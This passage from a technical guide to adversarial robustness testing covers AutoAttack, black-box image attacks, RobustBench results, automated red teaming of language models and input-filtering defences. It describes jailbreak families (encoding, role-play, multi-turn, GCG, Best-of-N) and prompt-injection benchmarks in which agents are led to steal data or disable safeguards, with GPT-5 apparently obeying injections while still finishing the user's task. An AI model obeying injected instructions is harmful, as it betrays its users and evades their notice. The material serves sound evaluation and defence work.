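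Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that doesn't require the user to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far.

*AutoAttack* runs four attacks. Two are forms of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

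An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks. This matters because attacks fail on different images. If one attack causes errors on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 60, running only the first gives a robust accuracy of 60%, running only the second gives 70%, and running both gives 40%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the figure was more than 10% lower. *Less is more* describes AutoAttack as the most used evaluation framework. Its creators recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

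### Testing the attack itself

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check whether an attack is strong enough by planting an adversarial input for it to find. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, some well inside the size limit and some exactly at it.
2. Keep the network as it is except for the last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups of copies apart.
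3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial input for the modified network. Otherwise skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it succeeds.

The tester also tries random changes, about one for each query the attack made. If these succeed too, the planted inputs were too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. An attack that passes the test may still be too weak for the original network, where adversarial inputs could be harder to find than the planted ones.

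### Searching without access to the model

A black-box tester can't compute gradients directly, but if the service returns a score for each class, the tester can estimate them by changing one number in the input at a time and watching the scores. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so each step of PGD would take over 3,000 queries, and a typical ImageNet photograph would need about 150,000. Square Attack avoids estimating gradients by making random changes to square patches of the image and keeping those that bring the model closer to an error. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

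If the service returns only the final label, most changes give the tester no feedback. A *label-based* attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class and moves it towards the original until just before the label changes back. Ten rounds of halving the search interval locate this boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The tester then tries small random changes to estimate the boundary's direction, moves along it towards the original image, and repeats the process. With 100 random changes and ten halvings, one round takes 110 queries, so 50 rounds take 5,500. The attack still fails if the final image differs from the original by more than the size limit.

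A *transfer attack* uses images made using a substitute model, so it needs only one query to the target per image. At $1 per 1,000 calls, a transfer attack on 1,000 images would cost about $1, while an attack that makes up to 5,000 queries per image would cost up to $5,000.

However, transfer attacks depend on a good substitute. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack that used its own gradients. When they built the same attack on a separately trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy that had no adversarial training, it was 86.0%, almost as high as on clean images. Differences in architecture can also keep an attack from transferring. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that images built to fool vision transformers did not fool ResNets, a more traditional type of image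 classifier, and vice versa. A failed attack from a single substitute is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

*RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark* introduces a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because standard attacks are unreliable on them.

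In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. RobustBench lists a network from their paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the original estimate was close. The top network on RobustBench in late 2020 scored 65.87%. An ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unmodified images scored 0.00%, and four published defences scored below 1.5%.

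Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leaders as of July 2026, all measured with AutoAttack:

| Test set | Size limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The limit for ImageNet is half the size of the limit for CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet result doesn't mean that large photographs are easier to defend than CIFAR-100's small ones. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes an adversarially trained network ignore small variations in its internal features. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

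Robustness also lowers a model's accuracy on unmodified inputs, called clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 of RobustBench's 186 models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the averages range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

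Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how common attacks are. The average robust ImageNet model gets 73.1% of clean images right and 46.7% of attacked ones. If its ordinary counterpart gets 81.6% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. A content filter might receive that many altered images, but most photo-sorting services would not. If a single successful attack would be very harmful, the robust model may be worth using even when attacks are much rarer.

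### Text and tables

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so PGD's steps have no direct equivalent for text. A common search instead removes one word at a time to find which ones the classifier relies on most. It then tries synonyms for each of those words, keeps the one that lowers the correct class's score most, and stops when the label changes. For a 20-word review with ten synonyms per word, this takes at most 20 + 200 = 220 queries, while trying every combination would take more than 10²⁰.

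The replacement must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If a tester swaps "terrible" for "terrifying" in a review of a horror film, the criticism may become praise, in which case the classifier should change its label. Counting such cases as successful attacks inflates the attack success rate. Testers can limit the search to words of the same part of speech and use software to reject sentences whose meaning has changed too much, but the software makes mistakes, so people should check a sample.

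For tabular data, a tester can replace PGD's projection with a repair step. After each change, the software restores the fields an attacker can't edit, rounds values that must be whole numbers, and recalculates any field calculated from others. Zeng and colleagues' attack on the loan model likewise enforced the instalment formula at every step. A field with a few fixed options, such as whether a borrower rents or owns a home, has no gradient, so the tester tries each option.

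Many fraud and credit models are collections of decision trees, which compare each field with a threshold. Their output stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD would fail on such a model for the same reason it fails on a defence that rounds pixels. Testers need a score-based or label-based search, or a neural network as a substitute for the model.

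### Open libraries and a sample test

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers the widest range of models among the libraries discussed here. According to IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety*, it works with neural networks in PyTorch and TensorFlow and with decision-tree libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM. ART includes run-time attacks, as well as tests for data poisoning, model theft and leaks of private training data. IBM started the project and donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

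People still use ART, but its releases have slowed. A June 2026 copy of pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 27,716 downloads in 30 days and a latest version of 1.20.1, from July 2025. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dates the last code change to around December 2025.

ART also has a serious security flaw. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists it as affecting versions up to 1.20.1, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, loads model files without a restriction that would stop a malicious file from running its own code. Until the maintainers fix this, testers should load only files they trust or run the tests on an isolated machine.

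Foolbox and CleverHans supply standard attacks on neural networks, including FGSM and PGD. TextAttack does the same for language classifiers. It divides an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method, and a tester can replace any of these separately. ART's case shows that a widely used library can be unsafe, so it's worth checking any library's release history and security reports before installing it.

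RobustBench also supplies its models as a package. ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* shows no change to the package's code between March and August 2025. The package's page, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, outlines a short test with Foolbox. With some extra bookkeeping, it runs as follows:

1. Load 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and their labels.
2. Load a robust model from the collection and measure its accuracy on the unaltered images.
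3. Run Foolbox's PGD attack on each image with ε = 8/255.
4. Count the images that the model still labels correctly, and save the ones it gets wrong.
5. Run AutoAttack on the images that survived.

If the model still classifies 510 of the 1,000 images correctly under both attacks, its robust accuracy is 51%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 54%, so this test could not reliably distinguish two models that differ by one or two percentage points if each were tested on a different sample. The interval accounts only for the choice of images, and a better attack could lower the figure much further.

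### Failures that a size limit misses

A network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels by a lot. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training with one measure of the size of a change gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests RobustBench models with attacks that may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or up to 100 of the 50,176 in an ImageNet photograph. The paper also reports how many images only one of two attacks succeeds on, and such images make combining attacks useful here too.

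Robust accuracy also does not measure how common adversarial inputs are within the limit. An image counts as a failure whether the classifier gets a single hard-to-find version wrong or half of all versions. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) therefore also measures the average distance to the nearest version that fools the model. A larger distance means failures are sparser and probably harder to find by accident.

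*Differential testing* doesn't need an attacker. The tester gives the same input to several models built for the same task and investigates any disagreement. Ahuja and colleagues describe DeepXplore, the first tool to apply this method to deep networks. Its developers tried it on digits, photographs, driving video, PDF malware and Android apps. DeepXplore uses gradients to search for changes to an input that make the models disagree and also raise *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input has activated. This measure is adapted from conventional software testing, where developers check how much of the code their tests have run.

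Ahuja and colleagues cite early studies that linked higher neuron coverage to a better chance of finding wrong classifications. This is weak evidence that coverage predicts faults, because adding inputs to a test set can raise both the coverage and the number of failures found. A fair comparison would use test sets of equal size. Coverage can help a tester choose varied inputs, but high coverage doesn't show that a model is safe or that testing can stop. For example, logistic regression is in effect a network with one neuron, so a single image can bring coverage to 100%. Yet FGSM made Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model misread nearly every digit.

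*Metamorphic testing* changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. If a tester flips a street photograph left to right, an object detector should find the same objects in mirrored positions. If the tester adds a car to an empty corner, the number of detected objects should rise. DeepTest, a tool for self-driving software, changes the lighting or weather in an image and checks that the steering angle stays the same. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, so the method is useful for unlabelled customer data. In one study that Ahuja and colleagues review, such rules caught 71% of implementation bugs on average. They can't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer both times. Testers also need to choose the rules carefully, because some changes alter the right answer, such as turning a 6 upside down, which makes it a 9.

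*Corruption tests* measure how well a classifier works on poor-quality images. ImageNet-C applies effects such as noise, blur, fog and compression to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives scores for large vision models, with higher scores being worse. One vision transformer scored 7.1 at the mildest level and 50.1 at the harshest. Larger models tended to do better. For example, of two models trained on the same data, the smaller averaged 33.3 and the larger 22.0.

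Many of these corruptions change pixels by far more than the limits usually set for PGD and AutoAttack. Darkening a photograph by a tenth of the full brightness range changes each pixel by about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual limit of 8.

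## Experiments that test language models with generated prompts

Testers of language models often use software to write the prompts and a judge model to identify which responses are failures. They use a judge model because a chatbot can answer one question acceptably in thousands of ways, too many to list in advance, whereas a classifier's test set comes with the correct labels, so software can count the errors.

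### The attacker-target-judge loop

Automated red teaming repeats a short cycle. For the pharmacy chatbot described earlier, it would run as follows:

1. The team writes *seed objectives*. Each describes one failure to look for, such as the chatbot recommending a child's dose that the label does not support.
2. An attacker turns an objective into a prompt. The attacker is either a language model with instructions to find failures or a library of fixed transformations, such as translating the request.
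3. The software sends the prompt to the target and records the response.
4. A judge model compares the response with the objective and gives a score, for example from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance.
5. If the score is too low to count as a success, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the score, and writes another prompt. The cycle ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

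This is a black-box search like Square Attack, except that the score comes from the judge instead of the target. The search therefore favours anything that raises the judge's score, including harmless responses that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, using questions generated by the same underlying model. To generate them, they prompted the model with the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The model wrote 500,000 different questions, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive.

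The researchers then used these failures to train the attacker. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded questions that drew offensive replies, raised the success rate more than tenfold, to over 40%. However, 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker mostly asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Most of the test therefore covered a single weakness. A success rate for generated prompts means little without a measure of how varied the prompts are.

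Perez and colleagues also compared their generated questions with questions written by paid human adversaries. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the attacking model's first batch. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 did not appear in the human dataset. People and software seem to find different failures, so it makes sense to use both.

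The same loop can test for other harms if the tester replaces the judge. A text search found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data. Another search found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, and some belonged to real people. A text search is more reliable than a judge model for the harms it can detect, but it can't recognise bad medical advice.

### Attack methods in current use

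Researchers still draw many seed objectives from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark whose test set contains 400 harmful requests. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used 100 of these requests to test five common attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The simplest sends the unchanged request several times. PAIR is a version of the loop above, with a language model as the attacker. GCG, which needs white-box access, adds a string of characters to the prompt and replaces parts of that string step by step to make an answer that agrees to the request more likely. A variant of GCG also uses the judge's verdicts to guide the search. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the prompt and samples up to 10,000 responses.

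These methods search for a prompt automatically. Testers also group attacks by the weakness they exploit:

- *Encoding* attacks change the form of a request but not its content, for example by writing it in Base64, a standard way of representing data as plain characters. They can work when a model is able to decode the text but its safety training covered mostly ordinary language.
- *Role-play* attacks present the request as part of a story or ask the model to act as a character. The model's training to stay in character then conflicts with its training to refuse.
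- *Multi-turn* attacks spread the request over a conversation, so that no single message looks harmful. Crescendo (2024), X-Teaming (2025) and *AMT-X* (2026) are examples. The judge has to read the whole conversation, because the last answer may look harmless alone.
- *Indirect injection* matters most for agents, which read web pages, emails and files as they work.

A test that covers only one family of attacks can miss a weakness to another, just as an image classifier may resist one attack in AutoAttack but fail against another.

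### Typos, spacing and paraphrase

Many difficult prompts come from people who mean no harm and type badly. To imitate them, testers change a prompt's spelling, case, spacing or wording while keeping its meaning. They call a model's resistance to such changes *semantic robustness*, and measure it by the drop in score:

drop = score on the original prompts − mean score on the altered prompts

Suppose a model scores 0.82 on the original questions, 0.66 with typos, 0.70 with extra spaces and 0.77 with paraphrases. The altered scores average 0.71, a drop of 0.82 − 0.71 = 0.11. This average can hide both gains and losses from individual types of change. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for generating such changes, warns that free paraphrasing sometimes improves accuracy.

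In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They report the drop under the worst change of each type (0.16 in the example above), so their figures are higher than mean drops would be. Changes to characters and words, such as typos and split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Asking Claude to reason step by step only slightly reduced its average drop under three of these changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

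Paraphrasing the questions lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have cleaned up the wording, so rewording by people could lower scores more. In a checked sample of the altered questions, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer them.

Even small drops in score can change which model looks best. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. However, they ran each prompt only once, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester should repeat the original prompts to see how much the score varies by chance.

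Other studies find smaller effects. On French questions, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports average accuracy losses of 0.63 to 1.79 points at the highest intensity, and losses of up to 4.02 points from keyboard typos alone. Larger models lost less accuracy in that study, but *LANTERN* (2026) finds no clear relation between size and robustness. The effect also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen models kept nearly all their accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the typo rate was 10%. Their accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from about 40% to 27%, but that was at a typo rate of 70%. A company should therefore measure the drop on its own task.

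### Testing agents

An agent can do harm without writing anything offensive, as in Google's test of the email assistant. The tester therefore has to examine the agent's tool calls and their effects as well as its text.

Early benchmarks of indirect injection simplified this problem. InjecAgent, from 2024, placed hostile text in the results of simulated tools. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases. AgentDojo had agents carry out realistic tasks with untrusted data. WASP tested agents that browse the web. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP distinguished partial progress towards the attacker's goal from reaching it. For example, an agent that opens the attacker's page but never submits the form has failed less badly than one that submits it.

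Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents that work through a computer's command line. The benchmark has 40 ordinary tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying an application, and 56 attacks. The attacks try to steal data, corrupt files, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install untrusted software. Each run takes place in an isolated container:

1. The software sets up the task and hides the attacker's instruction somewhere the agent is likely to look, such as a file, a file name or the output of a command.
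2. The agent works on the user's task, issuing one command per turn, until it finishes or reaches its limit on turns or cost.
3. Before deleting the container, the software checks it for traces of the attack, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server.
4. A judge model reads the record of the run and decides whether the injected text influenced what the agent did. Noticing or quoting the text does not count.

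Across 26,220 attacked runs without added defences, the average ASR was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the automatic checks. The two measures differ much more for some models:

| Model | ASR by judge | ASR by automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
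| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

Newer releases have replaced several of these models. The list shows no simple trend towards safety. GPT-5 did far worse than GPT-5-Nano, a smaller version with an ASR of 8.4%. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step in the task, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would probably have noticed nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR by the judge's count, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a cost limit cut its runs short.

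The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made mistakes. Its agreement with people was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a panel of three models from different companies reached 0.92. GPT-4o-mini tended to miss successful attacks, so the true average may be higher than 19.6%.

These rates also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own harness and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools. Only 102 of 456, or 22.4%, succeeded again. Some drop would be likely even in the same harness, because agents don't act identically on every run and the researchers repeated only successful attacks. Even so, a company should test its agent in the harness it will use.

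An agent's log may not show whether an injection caused an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a web page and later sends an email. A plain log records both events but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. To find out, testers can plant an address that appears nowhere else and run the same task without the injection for comparison.

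The test software can also fail. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited one agent benchmark, found four classes of defect that still produced plausible numbers, and measured how much each changed the main result. For instance, if a simulated email tool never sends anything, no data can leak and the attack success rate (ASR) will be zero for any agent. A tester can guard against this by including an attack that is certain to work, much as Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial images for a search to find.

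### How much a success rate can tell

If 6 of 200 attacks succeed, the ASR is 3% and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If 12 of 200 attacks succeed against a second model, its ASR is twice as high, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attacks without a success.

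These calculations assume that the attacks are independent. If a team makes 200 prompts by wording each of 20 objectives in ten ways, the prompts for one objective will tend to succeed or fail together. The uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives, and adding objectives reduces it more than adding rewordings.

An attacker who retries a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. When the ASR averages 1% across 100 objectives, the effect of retrying depends on how the successes are distributed. If each objective has a 1% chance per try, an attacker will achieve about 63 of them with 100 tries at each, but if one always succeeds and the other 99 never do, further tries add nothing. Testers should therefore record results for each objective separately.

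Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the temperature of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Temperature controls how random the responses are. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 samples rose with temperature. The added randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before.

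### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure that quantity accurately.

One published comparison broke the first condition by giving one attack more tries than the other. It reported an ASR of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for GCG. For each request, the new jailbreak sampled 392 responses and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got only one response. With 392 independent tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The new jailbreak may still be better than GCG, but this comparison can't establish that.

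Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 and sampling 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but any new jailbreak tested with many tries should have to outperform plain repetition.

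The 160 requests did not meet the second condition. They were supposed to violate providers' policies, yet one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A model that answers such requests will get a high ASR even if its answers violate no policy.

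### Errors by the judge

The judge affects an ASR in two ways. It misses some real successes and wrongly flags some harmless responses. If α is the true ASR, the average measured ASR is

measured ASR = (share of successes caught × α) + (share of harmless responses flagged × (1 − α))

Suppose two chatbots both have a true ASR of 50%. For the first, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, so the measured ASR is 38% + 8% = 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured ASR is 45% + 15% = 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the second chatbot looks much less safe. Using the same judge for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

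Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. One was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this job. The others were small general-purpose models with instructions to act as judges. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column follows from Gao's figures, which imply that people considered about 45% of the responses harmful:

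| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A tester could therefore report an attack success rate of 53% or 3% for the same responses. Larger judges may do better, and Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the small models' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. With a small model as the judge, a chatbot that apologises and then complies would often be rated safe.

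Gao suggests correcting an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. That works only if harmful responses are about as common in the test as in the labelled sample. His figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless responses. If a chatbot's true ASR is 1%, the measured ASR will be about 17%, and multiplying it by the classifier's precision of 0.835 still leaves 14%. Solving the formula above for α would recover the 1% if the judge's two error rates are the same on the new responses.

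False positives are therefore the bigger danger when testing a model that rarely fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes comparing candidate judges using 100 prompts and responses labelled by three experts. The researchers picked Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because it had the fewest false positives.

Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels on responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. The human labels agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance, and they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. A second judge is therefore a poor way to check the responses that the first one flags. The selection left out the obvious refusals that the first judge had correctly passed, so the results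 don't show how accurate judges are in general.

Attacks that sample many responses benefit most from a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a set of 1,000 harmless responses will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

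People should therefore label a sample of responses for each model and attack method, including some that the judge didn't flag. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged responses to save money, so their labels can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed.

### garak and promptfoo

Two open-source tools run such tests on models from any cloud provider. One is garak, which NVIDIA maintains. Each of its *probes* sends prompts meant to cause one type of failure, and its *detectors* check the responses. The report gives the model's failure rate on each probe. Some detectors only look for particular phrases, so they can count an unusually worded refusal as a successful attack.

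promptfoo is closer to the full loop. A developer writes a configuration file that describes the application and lists the risks to test, and a language model generates prompts to suit them. The tool can then apply transformations such as encoding or run multi-turn attacks. It can also run automatically whenever developers change their code. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring the company behind promptfoo and said that the project would remain open source. Microsoft's PyRIT is a similar open-source library, and Azure's own testing service builds on it.

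## Experiments on detecting and filtering adversarial inputs

Some filters look for signs of an attack in a batch of inputs, in a single input or in a customer's history of queries. Others clean every input without deciding whether it is adversarial. Most did well in their first published tests, where the attacker didn't know about the filter, but did much worse when someone attacked the filter as well as the model.

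### Batch tests and an added class

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from a model's training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. To find the difference, they compare a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of training data using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

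MMD = max over f of [average of f on one batch − average of f on the other]

Each f turns an input into a number, and the maximum is taken over a family of such functions. If both batches come from the same source, every f in the family should give them similar averages. Chance still produces some difference, so the test resamples the data 10,000 times to estimate how large that difference can be. It raises an alarm if chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time, so about 5% of harmless batches cause a false alarm.

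On handwritten digits, the test detected batches of 50 FGSM images in all 200 trials. It needed batches of 100 to detect an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image. It did not detect an attack on a decision tree that changed about one pixel per image, even in batches of 500. The test also can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. Every input in these batches was adversarial, and a service that receives one attack per thousand requests would almost never receive such a batch.

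To detect individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues gave the network an extra output class for them and trained it on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third attacked images. The network assigned 99.8% of new FGSM images at ε = 0.2 to the extra class, and 83.8% of images from the attack that changes few pixels. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, so its error rate rose by at least half. They acknowledge in a footnote that slower, optimisation-based attacks defeat the approach.

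### Comparing predictions on a simplified input

*Feature squeezing* relies on the observation that a small perturbation often stops working when the image loses some detail. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector that works as follows:

1. Make simplified copies of the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
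2. Run the model on the original and on each copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. Reject the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on the original, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on a copy. The differences add up to 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.4. The best detector for CIFAR-10 had a threshold of 1.14, so it would reject this image. The researchers chose the thresholds so that no more than 5% of legitimate training images had totals above them. This method requires no examples of attacks.

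The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false positive rate of around 5%. These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model, but only 21% of FGSM images. FGSM makes larger changes, which probably survive the simplification more often.

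*Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) simplifies an image as JPEG compression does, by converting it into a sum of coarse and fine patterns and discarding the fine ones. Keeping half the frequencies in each direction removes three quarters of the coefficients, but people can still recognise the picture. The filter flags the image if simplifying it changes the model's label. It needs no class probabilities, so a customer who sees only a cloud model's labels could use it, though each image would need a second call to the model. However, the label may also change for a harmless image that is ambiguous to the model.

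*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings easily evaded the combined detector, with minimal visible distortion.

### Cleaning the input

A service can also classify the simplified image instead of the original. When Xu and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to 4 bits per colour, accuracy under one Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0% to 84%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 93.1%. A median filter lowered clean accuracy more, to 89.3%. A detector avoids this loss on the images it accepts, because it keeps the model's prediction for the original.

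*Diffusion purification* cleans more thoroughly. It adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise in many small steps. With too little noise the perturbation remains, and with too much the model may produce a different object. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, well above what adversarial training achieved at the time. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested the method with a better-suited attack and measured about 47%. The purifier is random and takes many steps, and both are known causes of gradient masking.

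### Watching for series of similar queries

A black-box attacker who searches by trial and error has to send many versions of the same image. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, look for these near-duplicates. Comparing pixels directly would be too slow: one ImageNet picture took 23 minutes to compare with a million earlier ones. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round the pixel values, so that very small changes disappear.
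2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. Apply a one-way hash function to each run, together with a secret value. This turns the run into a number that the attacker can't predict.
4. Keep the 50 highest-ranked hashes as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with an earlier one.

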